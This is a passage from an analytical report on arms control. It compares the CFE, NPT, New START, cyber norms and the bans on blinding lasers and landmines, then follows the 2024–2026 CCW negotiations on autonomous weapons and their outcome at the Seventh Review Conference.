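NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It set equal limits for the two alliances on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters, including 20,000 tanks each. Zones centred on Germany made it harder to mass forces for a surprise attack, and inspectors could check the numbers on site. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, says the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons. The Open Skies Treaty let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the data.

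These treaties limited or revealed what armies had, and non-binding agreements covered what the treaties left out. A 1992 pledge limited troop numbers. The Vienna Document, which now covers all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), commits states to exchange data on their forces every year, announce large exercises and answer questions about unusual military activity. These commitments helped other states interpret what armies were doing.

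The system began to fail when states made a binding treaty depend on a non-binding promise. The Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the CFE Treaty took effect, so limits for two alliances no longer made sense. At a summit in Istanbul in 1999, the parties adopted a revised treaty with limits for each country, and Russia made a political commitment to withdraw its forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia ratified the revised treaty, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had fulfilled that commitment. Russia fulfilled it only in part, and the revised treaty never took effect.

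Russia could reasonably complain that NATO was blocking limits on weapons because of a separate territorial dispute. NATO could reasonably answer that the revised treaty required a host country's consent to foreign troops, which Georgia and Moldova did not give. The original treaty became more outdated as the dispute continued. In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation and stopped allowing inspections and sharing detailed data. It offered to keep sending overall totals, which it had been required to share, voluntarily as a sign of "good will".

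According to Arms Control Today, the United States left Open Skies in 2020 over a compliance dispute and Russia followed in 2021, leaving the Vienna Document as the main instrument still covering Russia when it massed troops around Ukraine. In January 2022 Russia told OSCE members that its exercise with Belarus was below the 9,000-troop threshold for notification, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026). NATO expected Russia to have about 30,000 troops in Belarus. Other states used the Vienna Document's procedures for questioning unusual activity, but Russia did not attend any of the meetings.

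The procedures did produce useful information. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's statement *Russia must cease threats and attacks against civilians and civilian infrastructure* (2026), a British diplomat called the refusal to engage an important early warning, but said such measures were never designed to stop a state determined to escalate. This is fair, but the Vienna Document was also weak because Russia could claim to comply by deciding for itself how to count its troops.

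Russia left the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend it, though the American suspension took effect only in December and the German one in April 2024. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2023), the US national security adviser, argued that suspension would strengthen deterrence by lifting restrictions on deployments and exercises that no longer bound Russia. The treaty's binding form still had some effect on the withdrawal, since Russia had to give 150 days' notice and attend a conference of the parties. In contrast, Russia simply stopped sending the annual data that the non-binding Vienna Document called for. NATO members also have a legal duty not to obstruct the suspended treaty's revival, although Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* doubts that this duty means much in practice and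 sees no way to revive the treaty.

Prospects for a replacement are poor. On 4 December 2026 Russia and Belarus declared that conditions were not right to discuss updating conventional arms control, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) that Russia's chief arms control negotiator in Vienna also rejected any independent role for the OSCE in a future system.

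Graef thinks any replacement must also cover long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems. In 2026 the OSCE's secretary general proposed moving away from equal numbers and towards openness about offensive capabilities and limits on destabilising behaviour, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). Rules on AI would probably also work better if they covered behaviour rather than numbers, because software cannot be counted like tanks. But in 2022 the rules on behaviour were the easiest for Russia to evade.

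### Nuclear weapons and missiles

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty also bars its parties from exporting certain nuclear equipment unless inspections apply, but it does not list the equipment. Exporting states agreed a list informally in the early 1970s, which made the binding rule usable.

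In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members apply them through their own export licences, so a company that ignores them can face criminal penalties at home.

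The mixture of binding and non-binding nuclear rules adapted well after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. Nuclear suppliers added controls on equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses in 1992. The IAEA did not agree a model protocol giving inspectors wider access until 1997, and each state then had to decide whether to accept it. The supplier lists changed faster because states did not have to ratify them, but inspectors needed binding rights to enter a site.

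The group's flexibility also let it exempt India in 2008 from its ban on supplying countries that do not accept full inspections, after the United States lobbied for the exemption. Supporters pointed out that India would open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors. Critics said that India was getting a main benefit of the treaty without giving up its weapons. The exemption seems unlikely to have encouraged other states to keep their treaty commitments.

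There is no general treaty on missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial states founded in 1987 and which now has 35 members, asks governments to be especially reluctant to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. It has probably slowed some programmes, but Iran and North Korea built long-range missiles anyway. No court can enforce the regime's rules, and in 2020 the United States, which has a large drone industry, reinterpreted them on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h less strictly.

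In 1995 the NPT's parties extended the treaty indefinitely. To win support for this, they also adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The zone still does not exist, and the dispute over it caused the treaty's 2015 review conference to fail. The treaty survived because its extension was already final. NATO members took the opposite approach with the adapted CFE Treaty, refusing to ratify it until Russia kept its promise to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova.

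The NPT is still under strain. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and now has nuclear weapons. The 2026 review conference, like the previous two, ended without an agreed final document, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* (2026). These documents are political statements, and the treaty remains in force without them, but repeated failure to agree on one may convince non-nuclear states that the treaty's five nuclear powers do not intend to disarm.

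New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty but said it would keep to the limits. For the next three years the limits depended on a voluntary promise, without the inspections and data that had made compliance easy to check. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two sides had already used, and it ended in February 2026 with no successor.

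The United States never ratified SALT II, the nuclear treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, but a non-binding promise preserved restraint for a few years. In 1981 the State Department said the country would not undercut the treaty if the Soviets also complied, and President Reagan confirmed this in 1982 after a long argument within his administration, as Lipson recounts. Either government could end the arrangement whenever it chose. By 1985 Reagan was accusing the Soviets of irreversible violations with a new missile, and in 1986 he abandoned the limits.

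### Cyber operations

No treaty deals specifically with cyber attacks by one state on another. In 2013 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. The Charter is binding, but states disagree about when a cyber attack amounts to a use of force, and most operations probably fall below that level. In 2015 another expert group added 11 voluntary norms.

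One of these norms is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through activity that breaches their obligations under international law, so it adds little unless states agree on what the law forbids. Another, that states should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, is considerably more specific.

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but no penalty that followed was serious enough to prevent NotPetya, a 2017 attack that caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The American and British governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.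 Russia has denied responsibility.

Defenders of the norms can say that nobody expected them to stop a determined attacker. The norms give governments a common standard when they jointly blame an attacker, and sanctions have followed some accusations. States have also set up a directory of officials to contact during an incident. These achievements are useful mainly after an attack, and there is little evidence that the norms have changed how major powers plan their operations.

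The UN cyber negotiations fit Shaffer and Pollack's account of rivals moving between forums. Russia has long wanted a cyber treaty, while the United States and its allies prefer voluntary norms, partly because they suspect that a treaty would increase governments' control over online content. In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel groups, one proposed by the United States and one by Russia. Both reached consensus in 2021, and both reaffirmed the 11 voluntary norms. In July 2025 states agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. It decides by consensus, so either camp can block a treaty or new norms.

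Even so, the cyber talks have kept the major powers in one process for more than twenty years, through several wars. They have done this largely by avoiding the question of binding obligations.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes from a distance, and the US military was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that October. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have since joined the protocol, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a banned laser on a large scale.

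Protocol IV's ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, and it has probably held because armies gave up very little. It does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident while guiding a bomb or measuring a distance, so commanders kept the lasers they valued most. Ordinary weapons could already do what a blinding laser would have done, and soldiers had good reason to fear being blinded themselves. Compliance looks excellent, but the ban's effect is harder to judge, since armies might have lost interest in these weapons anyway. It did at least stop a market before manufacturers and armies came to depend on it.

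Non-binding policy had a supporting role. The US Department of Defense announced its own ban shortly before the conference reached agreement, and that policy applied for more than a decade before the United States became a party to the treaty in 2009.

Landmines were in use worldwide, and many armies considered them essential. Because the CCW decides by consensus, its parties could agree in May 1996 only to restrict them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, with the support of campaigners and the Red Cross. This "Ottawa process" took just over a year. The resulting convention, which took effect in 1999, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

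Parties to the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Non-binding five-year action plans set targets for clearing land and helping survivors. A network of campaigners publishes an annual report on every country, including those that have not joined. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out, and Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine.

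In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that a threatening neighbour was free to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the fear of receiving the payoff of 0 for showing restraint alone. Supporters of the convention reply that mines mainly kill civilians, often years after a war, and that modern armies can cross minefields. The five governments evidently judged that delaying an invader justified the harm mines do.

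Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The convention does not provide for suspension, and a party that gives notice of withdrawal during a war cannot leave until the fighting ends. That restriction was meant for wars like this one, but it did not stop a country fighting for its survival from setting the convention aside.

The five departing states are still bound by the CCW's 1996 restrictions, which require mines to be detectable and armies to mark or monitor certain minefields. Diplomats once treated these restrictions as a disappointing compromise, but they now provide a minimum standard for countries that have left the stronger treaty.

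### What the lasting arrangements had in common

The table compares these arrangements on three points that might explain their fate.

| Arrangement | Did the main military rivals join? | Could others detect a breach? | Could members update it easily? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Yes | Yes, through inspections | No | Collapsed |
| Vienna Document | Yes | Partly | Yes in law, no in practice | Russia sends no data |
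| NPT with supplier groups | Mostly | Usually | Yes, through supplier lists | In force, under strain |
| New START | Yes | Yes, until inspections stopped | No | Expired |
| Cyber norms | Yes | Often, though proof can be slow | Yes, but by consensus | In place, often ignored |
| Blinding laser ban | Yes | Rarely | Not yet tested | Intact |
| Landmine ban | No | Often | Partly, through action plans | In force, five states have left |

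These seven cases show that a binding legal form and inspections were not enough to save an agreement. The CFE Treaty was binding and had thorough inspections, but it collapsed. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspections. Seven cases are too few to prove a theory, however, and the war in Ukraine damaged several of these arrangements at once.

The best explanation for why countries stayed in some arms control agreements and left others is whether restraint still served them after relations with their rivals worsened. A country without nuclear weapons usually benefits when its neighbours do not have them, even if it dislikes those neighbours. Armies had little reason to want blinding lasers in war or peace. Limits on tanks served Russia only while it accepted the political order in Europe. The landmine ban suited Finland and the Baltic states until they saw invasion as a real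 possibility.

Combining binding and non-binding rules also helped agreements adapt. The NPT's basic promises stayed the same while exporters revised the technical lists. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, put the details most likely to become outdated, such as limits for particular zones, into the treaty itself. For military AI, this suggests a few durable binding duties, with test methods and technical definitions in documents that officials can revise. It also suggests that no party should delay the binding part over a political promise in another dispute.

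Military AI lacks several of the conditions that helped the successful arrangements. Nuclear exporters can watch for uranium enrichment equipment, which few companies make, but targeting software requires no comparable equipment to monitor. Drones that resist jamming also have far greater military value than blinding lasers had. Both armies in Ukraine already use last-mile autonomy, so the chance to ban such weapons before armies depend on them has mostly passed. States also disagree about where to set any limits, since these would burden drone-producing countries more.

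Unal and Richard suggest that armed forces could tailor confidence-building measures and exchanges of information to AI. Experience with the Vienna Document suggests that such measures need triggers that a state cannot avoid by counting selectively. For example, a duty to explain any autonomous drone found outside a declared area would be harder to evade than a duty to announce exercises involving more than a certain number of drones.

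A few uses of AI more closely resemble the successful cases. Nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding an accidental launch, and no commander wants an unpredictable weapon. A ban on unpredictable weapons might therefore last, as the laser ban has, if states could agree on a test for unpredictability.

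## The attempt to write binding rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than a decade about which autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use and how to limit the others. Most of these talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also bans blinding lasers. In September 2026, the CCW's expert group reached consensus on the group's most detailed text so far. Two months later, the convention's parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty based on that text.

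### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW puts most of its rules about particular weapons in separate protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that chose to join it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a protocol or stop the others from starting to negotiate one. A government might block even a treaty that it would never have to sign, because a widely accepted treaty can influence customary law, make a weapon harder to sell and embarrass the states that stay out.

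The consensus rule has a reasonable defence. India told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW is the right forum because it brings major military powers together with a wider membership, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (This source is a transcript that the UN made with speech recognition software and does not treat as an official record, so the wording may be slightly off.) Campaigners are more critical. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle, who works on arms for the organisation, blames years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing" consensus.

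A consensus rule pushes states towards compromise only if each of them prefers some agreement to none. A government that is content with existing law loses nothing when talks stall, so it can hold out longer than the others.

The experts' mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and the elements are only possible parts of one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The group discussed the text in 30 days of formal meetings over the three years.

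### The December 2025 draft

The December 2025 version of the rolling text mixes binding and non-binding language. In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty. Diplomats often use "must" in non-binding texts for duties that they believe already exist, and "should" for advice. The GGE on LAWS used all three, along with a few other phrasings. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement, since governments disagree about what the law already requires.

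| Subject | Key words in the draft | Does it go beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | "can be characterized as" | It is new, but creates no duty |
| Using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | "It is prohibited" | No |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | "shall refrain" | Partly |
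| Human judgement and control | "is needed" | Disputed |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | "should ensure" | Mostly |
| Legal reviews, testing, training and steps against bias | "should" | Mostly, though many states already have a duty to review weapons |
| Individual accountability and investigation of incidents | "must" | Mostly not |
| Understandable controls and operating instructions | "should provide" | Partly |

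Under the draft definition, which diplomats call the "characterisation", a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target with no operator involved in those steps. States disputed almost every word. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it. The draft keeps the word but adds that a system still counts if it is used only to damage objects or injure people.

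The verb "identify" was also controversial. An earlier version of the definition had only "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a publication that follows the talks. Adding a third verb narrows the definition because a weapon must do all three things to count. A government could argue, for example, that a weapon that fires at whatever crosses its sensor detects a target without identifying it.

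The prohibitions all concern use. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and may not direct any autonomous weapon at civilians. They also may not use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". Under this last rule, the same drone can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A drone that attacks any large warship within 20 km might be acceptable in a stretch of open sea that the navy has watched all morning, but not near a busy port.

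One paragraph was more like a disarmament treaty. It said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these when they no longer needed them. The landmine convention has a similar exception.

The draft then becomes much softer. Human judgement and control "is needed", and states "should" ensure it by several measures. Besides limiting targets, time and area, they should prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters through machine learning while it operates. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio link, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, could satisfy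 this measure if it had a self-destruct timer.

The measures for the weapon's life cycle, from early research to use in the field, begin with the words "in addition to their legal obligations, should". The first measure is legal review, which Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties for new weapons. For the United States, India, Israel and Turkey, which are not parties, this measure is only a recommendation. Other measures include realistic testing and steps against automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

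The draft uses "must" again for accountability. States must hold individuals accountable, suppress violations and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. States "should" also give operators understandable controls and train them in the system's limitations.

The December draft uses mandatory wording mostly for duties that already exist and "should" for most of what is new. If states had adopted it word for word as a protocol, a party to Additional Protocol I would have taken on few new obligations. The protocol would still have given all its parties a common definition and a regular meeting at which to question each other, but it would not have set a limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets.

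Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The draft has this structure, but states disagree about which weapons to ban. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that have all of five features, which include being impossible to stop once launched and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government can support the two-tier approach in good faith and still ban almost nothing.

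### Control over a weapon and control over its effects

The longest argument was over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the United States rejected. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates said that humanitarian law does not require a fixed standard of human control and that such a standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. China's stated position is different: these weapons must stay under "meaningful human control" to comply with humanitarian law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*.

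In the final session, the chair suggested reversing the order of the words to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the delegates' reasons for and against the change. Israel's delegate said the old phrase suggested that somebody must control the system throughout its operation. The British delegate argued that armed forces need other controls besides human control. In the new order, "human" no longer describes "control", so a limit built into the software can more easily count as control. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

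Singapore gave the best practical reason for caution. Ireland had proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon system's operation. Singapore replied that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

A missile flying at 300 metres per second that appears on a ship's radar 9 km away will hit in 30 seconds. One officer might have time to approve a shot at it, but if ten missiles arrive together, the officer has three seconds for each. The crew can still decide before the attack to switch on the automatic mode only when they expect missiles, confine it to a sector with no civilian air routes and restrict it to low-flying objects heading for the ship.

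The ICRC accepts most of this. Its delegate agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this reading, the ship's crew is in control, and so is a soldier who fires an artillery shell that nobody can recall.

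The remaining, narrower dispute is over whether states must apply every measure in the list. The ICRC says each one is a minimum requirement, even if the details vary. Its delegate pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration and reflect what armed forces already do. Canada replied that the measures are not cumulative obligations and that states must be able to choose among them. Bangladesh worried that words such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC has the better argument about weapons that search for targets over land, because without limits on area and time it is hard to see how a user could anticipate their effects. Canada's view makes more sense for a ship's defences, where an additional cap on the number of engagements could leave the crew unprotected once it was reached.

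### What the ICRC would add

In August 2026 the ICRC called the chair's text a sufficient basis for negotiations but said it did little more than restate the law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions.

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of a mine in the landmine convention. The ban would not protect a tank's crew, because the target profile would represent the vehicle.

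The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not risk breaking the law. The law protects civilians, and it also protects combatants once they are wounded or surrender, but a sensor that recognises the shape of a soldier may not detect that the soldier is trying to give up. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

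The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to its normal route. A weapon programmed to attack that bus may find it after the soldiers have left. The December draft had a looser restriction, to "military objects", but this had been removed by July.

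This rule would have made the Zaporizhzhia strike much easier to judge. A petrol station and its propane tanks are at most military objectives by use. Programming a drone to look for propane tanks would itself have been a violation, so nobody would have needed to reconstruct what the operators knew or expected.

Armies would lose useful capabilities under both rules. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in ordinary cars and on motorcycles, which autonomous weapons could not target if they were limited to objectives that are military by nature. A weapon that recognises people could guard a trench or a border against an infantry assault at night. Five European states left the landmine convention so that they could use a weapon that does much the same job, so the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably meet resistance well beyond the United States and Russia.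 The restriction to military objectives by nature looks easier to accept, at least for weapons that search a large area without a radio link, because armies need those weapons most for attacking targets such as tanks and radars.

### The final week

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft of the experts' report without the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He said the issue might return in later negotiations.

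This is a general difficulty with mixing binding and non-binding rules in one text. Writing "should" makes a state's existing duty look optional, but "shall" looks like an attempt to impose that duty on states that don't already have it. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to cover the transfer and diversion of these weapons.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus that Friday night. The chair gives the date as 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", an old diplomatic practice of continuing past a deadline while officially treating it as not yet reached. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

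According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records participants' complaints that the December draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft included these three terms and explainability as requirements for how a weapon works, but the September report dropped all four. The chair told delegates that some governments did not regard these as agreed terms in humanitarian law.

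Their removal matters because they came closest to a test for unpredictable weapons. Brazil also complained that the report does not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Human Rights Watch adds that the report narrows its scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair and Brazil describe the scope somewhat more widely, as international law "applicable in armed conflict". Even so, the change weakens any reference to human rights law, which matters most when police use these weapons outside war.

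Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording, and Austria said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate described his concern as technical. He said that states belong to different treaties, so a text must state any legal principle correctly and clearly mark what is not law. This is a fair point, but the experts could have kept traceability as a recommendation instead of removing it altogether.

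The characterisation came out stronger. The chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid it by selling a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft that can also attack. The chair did not address whether a drone that needs only a software update to choose targets is already "capable" of doing so.

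Several governments then tried to settle in advance how others should read the report. Colombia wants future work to be based on both the report and the chair's statement about the characterisation. Turkey, speaking before the adoption, listed six paragraphs in which it reads "must" as adding no new duty. In the same United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Spain said the report follows the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that it does not. These disagreements are on the record, which makes them less dangerous than the ones hidden in the superpowers' vague 1972 agreement.

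### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni and ended early on Saturday 21 November after all-night talks. The experts had recommended only that the conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus on further work.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026),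 a Ukrainian report, cites the Guardian as reporting that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. LB.ua also counts Ukraine among the states that supported or could accept a protocol, although Ukraine's army relies on autonomy in drones as much as almost any other.

Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference again compromised on a verb and agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, as Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The new mandate goes further than the old one. The experts are no longer limited to elements of an instrument, and they may now recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But a single objection in 2028 would block that recommendation.

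Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Both views are defensible. The conference gave the experts a broader mandate than their previous one. But it also let the opponents of a treaty keep all their bargaining power for two more years, during which armies will go on buying and using these weapons. Procedural disputes also stopped the parties from carrying out their usual review of how states apply the convention.

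Thöni expects the next two years to clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which can only be regulated. If the group starts from that distinction, the ICRC's proposals will face difficulty, because they would prohibit weapons that existing law does not clearly ban.

In September, the United States had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year and subgroups on technical questions. Such a request can be a way to delay, but France, which supported negotiations, named some of the same gaps, including how states should review a weapon after they modify it. This suggests that the experts have unfinished technical work, whatever the American motive.

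### Majorities without a veto

Supporters of a treaty are in the majority in almost every forum, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority is not enough there. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. WILPF reports that the number passed 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

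The 163 votes in the General Assembly do not show that 163 governments would sign a treaty. Such a vote commits a government to little, and "an instrument" does not have to be binding. The group of 76 made a more specific commitment about what should happen next in Geneva.

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Resolution 80/57, passed in 2025, states that any weapon that users cannot operate in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used", but also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. These non-binding resolutions reflect states' opinions and keep the subject on the agenda.

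One of the majority's two ways around the veto is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, the UN has to convene a conference on it. Panama mentioned this option in September. The 70 parties that want negotiations exceed the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 parties. However, every party could attend the conference, and the CCW's parties have always adopted protocols by consensus, so opponents might still be able to block the protocol there.

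Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as those that banned landmines did. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 may be a closer precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference that March, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within a week. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not join, but China joined in 2020.

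South Africa wants a binding treaty but advised against moving the talks elsewhere because separate forums could deepen divisions. Singapore's delegate objected more bluntly, saying that a binding treaty would be the "gold standard" but that one without the states that make and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. Treaty supporters can answer that a treaty would at least bind the many states that might buy such weapons. Whether it would also put pressure on the producers depends on how useful the weapons are.

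### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegate said in September that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. He added that the weapons could reduce the harm that war causes. Turkey agrees that international law already applies fully, and the United States agrees in part. India worries that stigma would hold back research and peaceful uses of the technology.

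The best argument against a new treaty is that humanitarian law is deliberately general. It covered aircraft and guided missiles without a new treaty for each. A rule that bans an autonomous weapon even where it would be more accurate than a soldier could lead to more civilian deaths. Definitions written in 2026 may also be a poor fit for the weapons of 2036.

Austria replies that general rules leave each government to interpret them for itself, and that many national interpretations could undermine the law. This argument has some force, because no court is likely to rule on how long a Russian or American drone may search for targets. A specific limit is easier for allies, journalists and a state's own officers to apply. Panama argues that if nobody has defined what control an operator must have, prosecutors will find it hard to show that an operator failed to exercise it.

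Outsiders cannot easily assess the claim that autonomous weapons are more accurate. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Without that information, neither side can show whether these weapons kill more or fewer civilians. A government that makes the accuracy argument could strengthen it by publishing test results and investigations, but Russia did not offer to do so.

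Supporters of a treaty also argue that time is running out. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International wants limits before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. Drones that finish an attack after they lose contact are already largely entrenched, but this is less clear for weapons that choose people as targets. The UN's human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people unless states ban them. A treaty would not bind criminal gangs, but rules on manufacture and transfer could make the weapons harder for them to get. The experts deleted those rules from the text in September, so governments that take the warning seriously have a good reason to restore them.

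The CCW's revised protocol on mines partly addresses the objection about outdated definitions, since it has a technical annex and its parties meet every year to discuss how it is working. Switzerland told the preparatory meeting that it wants a binding instrument but is open to an "architecture" of legally binding and politically binding elements. The experts' text could be divided this way, with the prohibitions in a protocol and the testing measures in a declaration that officials could update. A ban on weapons that target people would have to go in the binding part, because an army that feared its enemy would not give them up on a recommendation alone.

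## Political declarations and UN resolutions on military AI

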